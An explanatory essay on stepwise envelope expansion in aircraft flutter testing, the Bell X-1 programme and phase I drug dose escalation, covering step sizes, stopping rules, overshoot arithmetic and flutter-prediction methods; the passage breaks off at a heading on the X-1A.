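# Incremental envelope expansion in flight testing and first-in-human drug trials, and its lessons for scaling AI

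## Why dangerous limits are approached in steps

Envelope expansion is the practice of finding the safe limits of a new machine or substance by raising one quantity in planned steps and checking for trouble after each. The name comes from flight testing. An aircraft's envelope is the range of conditions, chiefly speed, altitude and load, that its pilots have already shown to be safe, and test pilots extend that range a little at a time. Doctors who give a new drug to people for the first time do much the same with the dose. They start low, treat a few people, watch them, and go higher only if nothing bad has happened. The doses that people have already taken without harm can also be called an envelope. People who plan the scaling of AI systems face a similar problem, with training compute in place of speed or dose.

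Both fields approach dangerous limits in steps because the only conclusive way to find out whether a speed or dose is safe is to try it, and if it isn't safe, the test itself does the damage. An engineer may have excellent grounds for predicting that a wing will hold at 300 mph, and a pharmacologist for predicting that 500 mg of an antibody will do no harm, but confirming either prediction means flying at that speed or giving that dose. Tests on stand-ins, such as wind-tunnel models or laboratory animals, reduce surprises but don't rule them out. The *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), from the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, lists several ways animal tests can mislead: the drug may bind its target more or less tightly than in people, the target may sit in different tissues, and the cells may react differently once the drug has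 bound.

Past records also cannot establish how risky a new aircraft or drug will be. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025), the guide for test teams at Edwards Air Force Base in California, notes that test programmes can rarely compute meaningful accident probabilities because the systems are new, complex and unproven. For drugs, RAPS (2016), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported two severe incidents in about 14,700 early-stage trials in the EU since 2005, some 3,100 of which were the first use of a drug in humans. If both incidents are counted against the first-in-human trials, the rate is roughly one in 1,550. That is reassuring for the field as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the risk of the next drug, which may act on the body in an untested way.

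### The steps in a home-built aircraft and in a drug trial

Amateurs who build their own aeroplanes also expand the flight envelope, on a small scale. *Stage Three* (Bingelis, 1989), an article for these builders, advised them to use the first 25 to 40 hours of flying to work up gradually to the limits they hoped to set. Ordinary climbs, glides and stalls come first, and high-speed tests much later. The most dangerous of these tests is for flutter, a self-feeding vibration of a wing or tail that can destroy it within seconds. The pilot starts at cruising speed, slaps the control stick and watches whether it keeps oscillating. If it does not, the pilot flies about 5 mph faster and repeats the test, continuing up to the speed the designer specified or to about 10 percent above the maximum speed that the owner will mark in the cockpit.

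Airspeed is the escalation variable here, the quantity that rises with each step. The step size is a difference of 5 mph, though in other cases it may be a ratio. The observation period is the time the pilot waits after a step to see its effects. It lasts a few seconds for the stick and longer in the load tests, where Bingelis wants the structure inspected after each major increase. A stopping rule is a condition, written down beforehand, for halting the escalation. Bingelis has an informal rule that a strange noise, an unexplained vibration or difficulty with the controls must be put right before the next flight. A go/no-go decision is made between steps, to continue, hold, step back or stop, and in a home-built aircraft the pilot usually makes it.

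Professional teams write more of this down. Demsher requires them to put the build-up, the monitoring of critical measurements and the go/no-go criteria into the safety plan before testing starts. Each instruction must use "shall" rather than "should" and state who acts, when and how often. Phrases like "if able" are not allowed, because nobody can rely on them.

In drug testing, the stepwise approach is usually found in phase I trials. US federal regulations (*Phases of an investigation*, eCFR) define phase I as including the first introduction of a new drug into humans. Its purpose is to learn how the body handles the drug and which side effects come with rising doses, generally in 20 to 80 people. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes the common arrangement, in which cohorts of three to six people each receive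 one dose level and the dose rises from one cohort to the next.

A trial of rimteravimab, an antibody against the virus that causes COVID-19, is a typical example of dose escalation. In *Characterization of the VHH-Fc construct rimteravimab in healthy adults*, Jansen, Bockstal and colleagues (2026) gave single infusions of 250, 500 or 1,000 mg, doubling the dose at each step. In the healthy group, eight volunteers received each dose and six more received a placebo. Of these 30 people, 22 reported a complaint, most often a headache, and the investigators attributed none of the complaints to the drug.

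Many trials also proceed in steps within each cohort through sentinel dosing, in which staff dose one or two participants and watch them before dosing the rest. The *Randomised controlled phase I trial of a SARS‐CoV‐2 monoclonal antibody* dosed two sentinels in every dose group, one with the drug and one with placebo, before the other six participants.

The EMA sets minimum stopping rules for trials in healthy volunteers. Dosing halts if one person has a serious reaction, such as one that is life-threatening or requires hospital care, that the drug may have caused. It also halts if two people in the same cohort have severe reactions that don't count as serious. A review group must put its conclusions in writing before the trial moves on.

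### Healthy volunteers and patients

Jansen and colleagues tested rimteravimab in parallel in healthy adults in the Netherlands, whose median age was 25, and in patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in Belgium and Moldova, whose median age was 61. A headache in a healthy 25-year-old has few possible causes, and the placebo group shows how common headaches are without the drug, whereas a patient's headache may come from the infection. *Characteristics, Motivations, and Preferences of Healthy Volunteers in Phase I Clinical Trials* gives this difference as one reason for using healthy people, and adds that they usually tolerate unforeseen side effects better. Only tests in patients can show whether a drug helps treat the disease, but this trial had too few patients (27, with no placebo group) to settle that for rimteravimab.

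The larger difference is how much harm is acceptable. A trial that raises the dose in healthy volunteers accepts a chance of harming them in order to gain information. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* describes the goal of healthy-volunteer trials as inducing harm to learn how safe and tolerable a drug is. That is too strong for a trial like the rimteravimab one, which found no drug-related harm and was not a failure. Because healthy volunteers gain no health benefit from the drug, EMA considers it inappropriate to push them to the maximum tolerated dose, and generally wants their exposure kept within the range in which the drug has its intended effects. For patients with advanced cancer, it allows doctors, with good reason, to go beyond the highest dose tested in animals.

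The safety records differ accordingly. Karakunnel and colleagues cite an analysis of trials at Pfizer's own sites, in which 11,028 healthy volunteers had 34 serious adverse events and no deaths. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 trials with 4,604 young cancer patients and found fatal drug-related events in about 2 percent and a response to treatment in about 10 percent. One company's volunteers and a worldwide set of sick children are not directly comparable, but no difference in method would explain a gap of that size. Healthy volunteers are also not the norm everywhere. *Tracking a decade of phase I clinical trials in Italy* found that 46 of 1,051 registered phase I trials included them.

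### How far a step can overshoot

Suppose harm begins at an unknown threshold T, and each level is r times the one before. The last harmless level, L, is below T, so the next level, rL, is below rT. The first harmful level is therefore less than r times the threshold, which means less than twice the threshold if each step doubles the level and less than ten times if each step is tenfold.

Smaller steps take more time. If each step multiplies the level by r, a team needs about log R / log r steps to cover an R-fold range. A thousandfold range takes ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024) or three tenfold steps. With a week of observation after each step, the doublings take ten weeks and the tenfold steps take three. Steps of 10 percent would limit the overshoot to 10 percent, but the team would need 73 of them.

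Test pilots and doctors use very different step sizes partly because they have different ranges to cover. The air's load on an aircraft's structure rises with the square of speed, so going from 195 to 200 mph increases it by about 5 percent. The pilot Bingelis describes can take such small steps because cruising speed is already close to the limit. A drug trial that raised the dose by 5 percent at a time would need about 140 cohorts to cover a thousandfold range.

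The same overshoot can cause very different amounts of harm. Twice the threshold dose may cause nausea with one drug and organ failure with another. The EMA therefore bases the size of dose increases on how steeply harm rises with dose and how uncertain that relationship is. This calculation also assumes that the first dose is harmless. In the 2006 TGN1412 trial, the first dose put six volunteers in intensive care, so no choice of step size could have protected them.

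A team can overshoot a dangerous threshold by more when harm takes time to appear. If each step multiplies the level by r, the team takes a step every t, and harm becomes visible only after a delay d, the team will take about d/t further steps before anyone notices. The level will then be about r^(d/t) times the one that did the harm. For example, if the level doubles every month and the harm takes three months to show, the level will be 2^3, or eight, times the one that did the harm. That first harmful level may itself have been almost twice the threshold, so in the worst case the team will be at nearly sixteen times the threshold.

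Smaller steps do not help if the overall pace stays the same. If a team used to double the level every four weeks and now raises it by a factor of 1.41 every two weeks, the level still doubles every four weeks, and the team is just as far past the harmful level when it learns of the harm. To reduce that overshoot, the team has to raise the level more slowly or detect the harm sooner.

EMA gives the example of a trial that requires 48 hours of safety data before the next dose level, in which a significant event occurs seven days after dosing. If such a trial doubled the dose every two days, three more cohorts would have received the drug by then, the last at eight times the dose given to the cohort that had the event. To take account of late events, EMA has each review include the data from all earlier cohorts. It also lets a protocol allow for a longer review, but always requires a formal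 amendment to shorten one.

### What the method depends on

The first condition for this arithmetic to hold is that the hazard increases with the variable being escalated. This can fail in ordinary ways. Jespersen (2021), a US Navy test pilot, gives two examples in *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*. At high altitude, the T-38C jet trainer's engines are prone to stall or flame out at lower speeds, so a plan that runs from slow to fast would begin at the most dangerous point. In the T-6B, a propeller trainer that rolls slowly, a small sideways movement of the stick can end in a steep dive, and a larger one is safer. Jespersen wants teams to revisit the order of their test points as they learn. In drug trials, the dose may not track exposure, the amount that actually circulates in the body. The EMA gives exposure more weight than dose because in some drugs exposure rises faster,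 so doubling the dose more than doubles the amount in the blood.

Second, serious harm has to be preceded by a warning sign, such as an abnormal blood test, a mild symptom, or a vibration that takes longer to die away than it did at the last speed. Without one, a team that raises the level in steps will discover the limit only when the harm occurs. EMA asks companies that run trials to consider, when choosing increments, how reliably their staff can detect an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible. Bingelis warns that flutter can break up an aircraft before the pilot can react.

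The third condition is that the warning must appear within the observation period. The patients who received rimteravimab stayed in hospital for at least 72 hours, but the drug's half-life, the time its concentration takes to fall by half, was 11 to 16 days, so they went home with much of it still in their bodies. Jansen and colleagues followed them to day 29, and researchers in the other antibody trial took samples for 89 days. Long follow-up is valuable, but it differs from a long observation period because the next cohort may already have had its dose when a late result comes in. The result can then protect only later cohorts.

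The fourth condition is that going one step too far does limited harm, since a team that looks for a boundary in steps should expect to cross it eventually. Bingelis's pilot flies high, wears a parachute, and strikes the stick to test for flutter only when the nose is coming up and the speed is already falling. In a drug trial, a sentinel keeps the first exposure at each new dose to one person. EMA also suggests a slow infusion instead of a quick injection where that would let staff stop the dose partway, and wants resuscitation equipment at hand and an intensive care unit within reach. Such precautions matter more in drug trials than in flight tests, because a pilot can often slow down in seconds, while a volunteer who has received a full dose of a long-lasting drug has to wait for the body to clear it.

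## Testing an aircraft for flutter at rising speed

Flutter can occur at almost any speed. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), a NASA survey, dates the first recorded case to 1916, when the fuselage of a Handley Page bomber twisted in time with its elevators, and mentions home-built aeroplanes that fluttered at 55 mph. Until the mid-1930s, test pilots usually flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed and watched how the structure behaved. The stepwise test that replaced this practice relies on damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away, which engineers can measure while the aircraft is still safe.

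### How a wing draws energy from the airflow

A wing vibrates in distinct patterns called modes, each with its own natural frequency. In bending, the wingtip moves up and down. In torsion, the wing twists, which increases lift when the leading edge rises and reduces it when the leading edge falls.

The timing of that changing lift determines whether it adds energy to the vibration. If the lift peaks when the wing is at the top of its travel, the air helps the wing on the way up and hinders it equally on the way down, so the wing gains no energy over a full cycle. If the lift peaks when the wing is moving upward fastest, the air pushes in the direction of motion throughout the cycle and adds energy to the vibration.

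In a simplified wing, let the height be h = h₀ sin ωt and the twist θ = θ₀ sin(ωt + φ), so that φ is the angle by which the twist runs ahead of the bending. If the extra lift is cqθ, where c is a constant for the wing and q measures how hard the air loads it, the average power that the air delivers is

P = ½ c q h₀ θ₀ ω sin φ

P is zero when the two motions are in step and greatest when the twist is a quarter of a cycle ahead. If the twist lags, P is negative and the air damps the vibration. The air also damps bending directly, because a wing moving upward meets the flow at a slightly lower angle and loses lift. At a given altitude, that loss grows in proportion to speed, whereas q grows with the square of speed, so at some speed the twist can add energy to the vibration faster than the damping removes it.

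At low speed, the wing's bending and torsion have different frequencies and drift in and out of step, so the energy the wing gains from the air and the energy it loses largely cancel. As speed rises, the air forces act like additional springs and shift the frequencies, often towards each other. Once bending and torsion settle at a common frequency, the phase angle between them stays fixed and the wing can take in energy cycle after cycle. *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations* (Schlippe, 1936) describes a wind-tunnel model with a bending frequency of 8.5 cycles per second and a torsion frequency of 13.3, whose wing fluttered at 10.7.

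### Dynamic pressure and Mach number

The q in the formula is the dynamic pressure, the main escalation variable in a flutter test:

q = ½ρV²

Here ρ is the density of the air and V is the true airspeed, the aircraft's speed relative to the air. Air density is about 1.225 kg/m³ at sea level and 0.414 kg/m³ at 10,000 metres. At 200 metres per second (389 knots), the dynamic pressure is ½ × 1.225 × 200² = 24,500 pascals at sea level, but only about 8,300 pascals at 10,000 metres. A crew that found 200 m/s harmless at 10,000 metres and then descended to sea level at the same true airspeed would nearly triple the load on the structure.

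Engineers often express dynamic pressure as equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that gives the same q. In the example, 200 m/s at 10,000 metres corresponds to an equivalent airspeed of 116 m/s.

Flutter depends on how close the aircraft is to the speed of sound as well as on dynamic pressure, because near that speed shock waves form on the wing and change where and when the lift acts. To reach a dynamic pressure of 24,500 pascals at 10,000 metres, the aircraft would have to fly at about 344 m/s, which is faster than sound at that height. Engineers therefore also track the Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. Kehoe calls the range around Mach 1 the most critical for flutter, and describes the usual practice as flying a series of test points in increasing order of both dynamic pressure and Mach number.

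A team can separate the two effects by holding the Mach number constant while descending into denser air. Going from 20,000 to 10,000 feet at constant Mach number raises the dynamic pressure by about half. NASA Tech Briefs describes a simulated test in which an F/A-18 fighter stayed at Mach 1.2 and the dynamic pressure rose only because the aircraft descended.

### Von Schlippe's method and the early losses

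The German aircraft company Junkers carried out the first formal flutter test in 1935. German regulations set an aircraft's highest permitted speed at 75 percent of its estimated flutter speed. Many fast aircraft could not meet that limit, so the company had to fly them at one and a half times their level speed to show that no flutter occurred. Schlippe wanted a way to find the flutter speed without reaching it.

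Schlippe took the idea from the buckling of a thin rod. A rod under a slightly off-centre load bends a little at first, then more and more steeply as the load nears the buckling point. An engineer can plot the bending against the load and extrapolate the curve to estimate the buckling load without breaking the rod. Schlippe applied this method to vibration. A motor with an off-centre weight shook the structure across a range of frequencies, a recorder measured the largest swing, and the crew repeated this at higher speeds. For a given shaking force, the swing at resonance is inversely proportional to the damping, so it grows without limit as the damping approaches zero.

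On the wind-tunnel model, the curve predicted flutter at 24 m/s, and the wing did flutter at that speed. A second trial failed because the shaker, placed at the trailing edge, forced the wing into a motion that the air damps, in which the trailing edge leads. A badly placed shaker could therefore make a wing look safer than it was.

Junkers tried the method on a real aircraft, the Ju 86, before completing the calculations and wind tunnel tests that Schlippe thought it needed. Without balance weights on the rudders, the curve indicated flutter at a speed where the rudders had already fluttered by accident on an earlier flight. With the weights fitted, the vibration did not rise steadily at speeds up to 400 km/h.

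The method worked on several German aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during flight tests. Kehoe gives weak shaking and poor measurement as the probable causes. American teams tried the method in the 1940s, and a test of the Cessna AT-8 in 1941 narrowly avoided destructive flutter. Their instruments recorded on photographic paper, which someone had to develop before anyone aboard could see a warning.

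### One test point from start to finish

Preparation begins on the ground. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (FAA, 2024), describes how a team supports the whole aircraft so that it can vibrate almost as freely as in flight, shakes it, and measures the frequency, shape and damping of each mode. Engineers check a mathematical model against the results of this ground vibration test, then calculate how each mode should change with speed. *Dornier Seastar CD2* (Graf and Vollan, 2026) describes such an analysis for that amphibious aircraft, which completed its flutter flights in November 2025. The analysis identified two critical combinations of bending and torsion, one in the wing and one in the tail, so the flight team knew which modes to look for.

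In the 1950s, Boeing built scaled models of its B-52 bomber and ran them in a wind tunnel until they fluttered. Bartley's *Flight Flutter Testing of Multi-Jet Aircraft* explains that Boeing used models because a full calculation would have needed about 20 independent motions, too many for the computers of the day. The company then flew the aircraft only at speeds that the tunnel tests or analysis had already cleared with a margin. Because fuel in the wings changes their weight and therefore their flutter speed, the crews had to test 28 fuel loadings for one version alone.

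The pilot brings the aircraft to the planned altitude and Mach number and holds it there while the test team makes the structure vibrate. A sharp movement of the controls is a cheap way to do this, but it rarely excites vibrations faster than about 10 cycles per second. Test teams have also used small rockets that fire for about a fiftieth of a second, moving weights inside the wing, and small vanes that oscillate at the wingtip. Some rely on turbulence, which costs nothing but often excites only the slower vibrations.

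A test that doesn't shake the aircraft hard enough can miss flutter, making an unsafe speed seem to lie inside the safe envelope. Kehoe describes a 1950s test of a tail fin in which the pilot pulsed the rudder at one speed without incident, and rockets later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a small Transavia aircraft passed a flutter test that used control pulses and turbulence, but its rudder and tail boom later oscillated violently in rough weather.

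Sensors on the structure measure its response, and a radio link sends the data to engineers on the ground. If one peak of a dying vibration has height x₁ and the next x₂, the damping ratio ζ is roughly ln(x₁/x₂)/(2π). A vibration that falls from 10 millimetres to 8 in one cycle has a damping ratio of about 0.036. NASA's test team for the X-56A, an experimental flying wing, required a ratio above 0.04, so it would not have continued with that result (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023, *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft*). To meet the requirement, each peak must be at least 22 percent smaller than the last.

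The engineers compare the measured frequencies and damping with the prediction and with earlier test points, then estimate what they will be at the next speed. The test director, who speaks to the crew by radio, then decides whether to continue. On the X-56A, the test could continue only if the pilot also found the aircraft controllable and the control system had enough margin at the current speed and was estimated by the engineers to have enough at the next.

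Boeing raised the B-52's speed in steps of 5 to 20 knots. A test point that used only control pulses took about 3 minutes, including the analysis, and one that also used a vane took about 15 minutes. Flutter appears almost as soon as the conditions for it exist, so the crew has to wait only for the measurement. The total effort can still be large. The F-14 fighter, for example, needed 489 separate shaker sweeps.

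Kehoe considers the acceleration from one test point to the next the most critical part of a flutter test. While the aircraft accelerates, the engineers watch the raw vibration traces but have no calculated damping, and flutter may begin before the aircraft reaches the next test point.

### Extrapolating the damping

The most common way to predict the flutter speed is to plot damping against speed and extend the line to zero damping. This works when damping falls gradually. In tests of a KC-135 tanker with upturned wingtips, two modes at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second coupled as speed rose, and the damping fell steadily until the team judged it unsafe to continue. For an F-16 fighter with a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line closely predicted the onset of instability. Kehoe could check that prediction because the F-16's oscillations stop growing at a limited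 size, so the pilot could safely fly to the point of zero damping.

Suppose instead that a team measures damping ratios of 0.060 at 300 knots, 0.058 at 320 and 0.056 at 340. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 900 knots. But if two modes start to couple strongly at 345 knots, the damping may vanish by 355, and the next step, to 360, would take the aircraft past that speed. Fitting a different curve would not help, because all three measurements come from speeds at which the modes had hardly begun to interact. Stepwise testing depends on a warning appearing at a test point before the harm occurs, and here the damping drops sharply between two test points.

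Stringham and Lenk's 1958 paper *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one case in which the decay of vibrations at lower speeds correctly predicted flutter, and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible. Their team had adopted routine pulses and explosive charges after an aircraft fluttered at a speed lower than one it had already flown.

The B-52 tests went better. At high speed with empty external tanks, the mode with the lowest damping in flight began to lose damping, though in the wind tunnel it had neither fluttered nor shown low damping. Boeing's engineers found that the wind tunnel model had the wrong stiffness where the engines hang from the wing. When they corrected it, the tunnel and flight results agreed well. The flight test exposed the model's error before anyone was hurt, but Bartley also explains that the aircraft's heavy, slowly vibrating structure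 made it safer to test, because it lost damping well before flutter and its oscillations would have grown slowly.

### The flutter margin

In the 1960s Norman Zimmerman and Jason Weissenburger proposed a measure that uses the frequencies of the two coupling modes as well as their damping. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the two frequencies in radians per second and β₁ and β₂ the rates at which the vibrations decay. Write D for (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2, S for (ω₂² + ω₁²)/2, and b for (β₁ + β₂)/2. The flutter margin is

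F = [D + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]² + 4β₁β₂(S + 2b²) − [D(β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁) + 2b²]²

F is positive while both modes are stable and zero when either decay rate reaches zero. When the damping is light and the frequencies are well apart, the expression reduces to approximately

F ≈ β₁β₂(ω₂² − ω₁²)² / (β₁ + β₂)²

This shorter form shows that F falls as the frequencies approach each other, even if the damping has not yet changed much. A plot of F can therefore reveal the coupling sooner than a plot of damping alone.

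The margin is a quadratic in dynamic pressure because of how the air enters the equations of motion. For two modes, those equations lead to a polynomial s⁴ + a₃s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀, and a standard test for stability, the Routh criterion, requires

F = a₂(a₁/a₃) − (a₁/a₃)² − a₀ > 0

The air's springlike forces are proportional to q. Under the method's simplifying assumptions, a₂ and the ratio a₁/a₃ each change along a straight line as q rises, and a₀ contains no power of q higher than the square. Multiplying two straight-line terms gives a quadratic:

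F = f₀ + f₁q + f₂q²

Three measurements are enough to fit the quadratic. Suppose a team finds flutter margins F of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.70, scaled to the first value, at dynamic pressures q of 5, 10 and 15 kilopascals. The quadratic through these points is F = 1 + 0.01q − 0.002q², which reaches zero at 25 kilopascals, an equivalent airspeed of about 393 knots. A straight line through the last two points would reach zero at 32.5 kilopascals, or 448 knots, so the team would overestimate the flutter speed by 55 knots.

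The fit is also sensitive to measurement error, because extrapolating the curve to zero can considerably magnify an error in a low-speed measurement. If noise changes the last value to 0.74, the predicted flutter point moves from 25 to 28.6 kilopascals, or from 393 to 420 knots.

### Five predictions and a wing that fluttered

Flutter predictions are hard to check because most test programmes stop well short of flutter. Bartley describes Boeing's experience as mainly "negative agreement", meaning that wind tunnel tests predicted no flutter in a certain range and none occurred in flight. This confirms the cleared range but doesn't show how close the flights came to the real flutter boundary.

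*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compares predictions with actual flutter, which is rarely possible. NASA attached a wing 1.5 feet long and weighing 2.66 pounds to an F-15 fighter and flew it through 21 test points. On the last of its four flights, the wing fluttered and broke at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots.

Four of the five methods use only flight data. Besides damping extrapolation and the flutter margin, Lind tried one that tracks the outline of a decaying vibration (the envelope function) and one that fits a statistical model to the wing's response to turbulence. The fifth, the flutterometer, which Lind had helped to develop at NASA, also uses a mathematical model of the structure. It compares the model's response with the one measured in flight and adds enough uncertainty for the range of possible models to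 cover the measurement. It then calculates the lowest speed at which any model in that range would flutter.

Using only data from one Mach number at a time, the methods gave these flutter speeds, in feet per second:

| Mach | Damping | Flutter margin | Envelope | Turbulence model | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | none | 732 | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | none | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
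| 0.65 | none | none | none | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | none | none | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | none | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

"None" means that the fitted curve produced no usable speed. The flutterometer always predicted flutter slightly below the reference speed, which is the safe side. But the comparison probably favours the flutterometer, because the wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8 and the other reference speeds come from a model. At Mach 0.80, the flight-data methods were all within 2 percent of the reference speed, but three of the four predicted flutter above it.

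Lind also combined the test points from all Mach numbers, as a team would during an actual expansion. Below an equivalent airspeed of 350 knots, the flight-data methods gave scattered predictions of the flutter speed or none, because the measured damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots. Above that speed they converged on the correct 460 knots, and damping extrapolation and the flutter margin did particularly well. Poor data also made the predictions worse, since only 15 of the 21 points gave a usable estimate of damping for the critical mode.

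The flutterometer predicted a reasonable, conservative flutter speed from the first test points. But it stayed conservative and did not converge on the true value, because Lind's version never corrected its model as better data arrived. He suggests relying on it at low speed and shifting to the flight-data methods as the aircraft approaches the predicted boundary. This makes sense for a wing like this one, which gave about 110 knots of warning. If the damping collapses within a single speed step, the team never gets the high-speed measurements that the flight-data methods need, and it depends on the model being right.

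### Flying the X-56A past its flutter speed

Designers normally keep flutter outside the flight envelope by making wings stiff, which adds weight. Lockheed Martin built the remotely piloted X-56A for the US Air Force, and NASA flew it to test whether an active control system could make a lighter, more flexible wing safe. The X-56A's main flutter mode couples wing bending with pitching of the whole aircraft, and the wings bend up as the centre pitches up.

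In 31 flights, NASA's team raised the speed from 60 to 120 knots, in steps of 10 knots until the aircraft was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed and in steps of 5 after that. The flutter margin predicted the flutter speed poorly at low speed, as Lind had found, but was correct to within 1 knot when the aircraft was 10 knots from flutter. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel aboard and at 114 with a full load.

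To confirm that the control system was suppressing real flutter, the team switched it off in flight. A quick movement of the outer control surfaces started a vibration, and the computer then froze all the surfaces for a set time before taking control again. The team also increased the freeze time in steps, from one cycle to as many as three or four. About 2 knots beyond the onset of flutter, the third swing came close to the test limits, and the team stopped raising the speed in these tests. The team continued to 120 knots with the control system on.

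These flights show that a team can cross a flutter boundary and return, provided that the instability grows slowly enough for the controls to suppress it. The safe range then depends on both the controls and the structure, and a fault in either can shrink it. Small speed steps did not prevent one loss in the programme. Schaefer and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin flew a nearly identical aircraft successfully with stiff wings, then lost it on its first takeoff with flexible wings. An aircraft has to reach takeoff speed before anyone can test it in flight, so the change of wings came as one large step.

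### The margin for certified airliners

An airliner must be free of flutter well beyond any speed its pilots should reach. The US rule, *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, sets the margin at 15 percent in equivalent airspeed above the design dive speed, at both constant altitude and constant Mach number. The design dive speed is the highest speed for which the manufacturer designs the aircraft. If it is 400 knots, the aircraft must be free of flutter up to 460 knots. Dynamic pressure rises with the square of speed, so it is about 32 percent higher at 460 knots. US rules in the 1940s required a 20 percent margin in speed.

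The rule requires flight tests only up to the dive speed demonstrated in flight, and manufacturers rely on calculation, ground vibration tests and wind-tunnel models for the last 15 percent. Because that range need not be flown, the rule also requires the aircraft to keep a proper margin of damping, with no "large and rapid reduction" as it nears the dive speed. The FAA wants manufacturers to look for a clear trend of damping against speed. If they cannot find one, they have to fly enough test points to be confident that the damping is not trending toward flutter.

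The FAA sets no minimum damping for flight tests, but it describes a common standard for flutter calculations. Up to the design dive speed, the important modes should be stable even without damping from the structure itself. Between that speed and 15 percent above it, they may rely on a small amount of structural damping, equivalent to a damping ratio of 0.015.

The requirement also covers vibrations that stop growing before they break anything. The Boeing 747-8F freighter has an oscillation that starts by itself and never quite dies out, but stays limited in size. Boeing proposed a system that moves the outer ailerons to reduce the oscillation without eliminating it. In its *Special Conditions* for the aircraft, the FAA nevertheless classed the oscillation as an instability, which the rule does not allow in an airliner.

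## The Bell X-1, X-1A and X-2: planned and unplanned increases in speed

An aircraft that is free of flutter can still become uncontrollable as it flies faster. In November 1941, the test pilot Ralph Virden put a Lockheed P-38 fighter into a steep dive, and the elevators, the hinged flaps at the back of the tailplane, no longer raised the nose. At about 535 mph, the disturbed air behind the wings tore off the tail, and he died. Engineers could not study such speeds properly in a wind tunnel, because between Mach 0.8 and 1.2 shock waves from the model bounced off the tunnel walls and spoiled the measurements. *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight* (Young, 1997), an Air Force history, describes the plan to take the measurements in flight instead, using a rocket aircraft called the Bell X-1.

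### The X-1 from Mach 0.85 to 1.06

The X-1's two sponsors disagreed about how quickly to increase its speed. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, wanted to go faster in small steps and study each one thoroughly, which would take at least a year. The US Army Air Forces, which became the US Air Force in September 1947, wanted to pass Mach 1 as soon as possible. They ran separate programmes with separate aircraft, though NACA engineers analysed the data from both. In the Air Force programme, the pilot Chuck Yeager, the engineer Jackie Ridley and Bell's adviser Dick Frost heard the NACA's recommendation before each flight, then chose the next Mach number themselves.

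A B-29 bomber carried the X-1 up and dropped it at 20,000 feet or more. Height reduced the load on the structure if the aircraft suddenly pitched up or down. At Mach 0.8, the dynamic pressure is about 250 pounds per square foot at 30,000 feet and only about 65 at 60,000. Bell's own pilots had already reached Mach 0.82, and Yeager's nine powered flights went on from there:

| Date in 1947 | Top Mach number | What happened |
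|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 0.85 | Yeager broke the agreed limit of 0.82 |
| 4 September | 0.89 | Light buffeting from 0.87; right wing heavy |
| 8 September | 0.88 (uncorrected) | Repeat flight, because the data link had failed |
| 10 September | 0.91 | Nose rose near 0.90 |
| 12 September | 0.92 | Severe buffeting |
| 3 October | 0.92 | First flight with a faster motor to tilt the tailplane |
| 8 October | 0.945 | Full back stick would not stall the aircraft |
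| 10 October | 0.997 | Elevator had almost no effect |
| 14 October | 1.06 | Smooth flight past Mach 1 |

Yeager also previewed the next step by rolling the aircraft over at the top speed of a flight and pulling it into a turn at about three times the force of gravity. This made the air over the wing flow faster, so he felt the buffeting he would meet in level flight at a higher Mach number.

On 10 October Yeager pulled back on the controls when his instruments showed Mach 0.94, and almost nothing happened. A shock wave had formed along the elevator's hinge. Pressure changes cannot travel forward through supersonic air, so moving the elevator no longer changed the lift on the fixed part of the tailplane in front of it. But the X-1 stayed steady, and he could shut down the engine, slow down and land.

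The designers had prepared for this failure. The NACA had specified that the pilot be able to tilt the whole tailplane, or stabiliser, in case shock waves disabled the elevator (foreword to Williams, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1948, in *Air Force–NACA Conference on XS-1 Flight Research*). Yeager had so far used the movable stabiliser only at lower speeds. Ridley calculated that movements of a quarter to a third of a degree would be enough to control the aircraft, and the team tested the mechanism on the ground the same afternoon. On 14 October Yeager tried it at indicated Mach numbers of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.92, all speeds he had flown before, and only then accelerated. He reached Mach 1.06 at 43,000 feet, and NASA's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* describes no violent buffeting or loss of control.

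The programme was less orderly than the table suggests, because the team did not know how large its steps were. The first analysis of the 10 October flight put the top speed at Mach 0.957, only 0.012 above the previous flight. NACA engineers reworked the data over the weekend and got 0.997, so the step had been more than four times as large as first calculated. The X-1 survived this accidental large step because the failure it met was mild. The pressure sensors that measured airspeed were least accurate near Mach 1, where accuracy mattered most. Williams and colleagues reported that the wing sensor's error in static pressure grew from about 1 percent at Mach 0.8 to about 8 percent just above Mach 1.

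### The X-1A's jump to Mach 2.44

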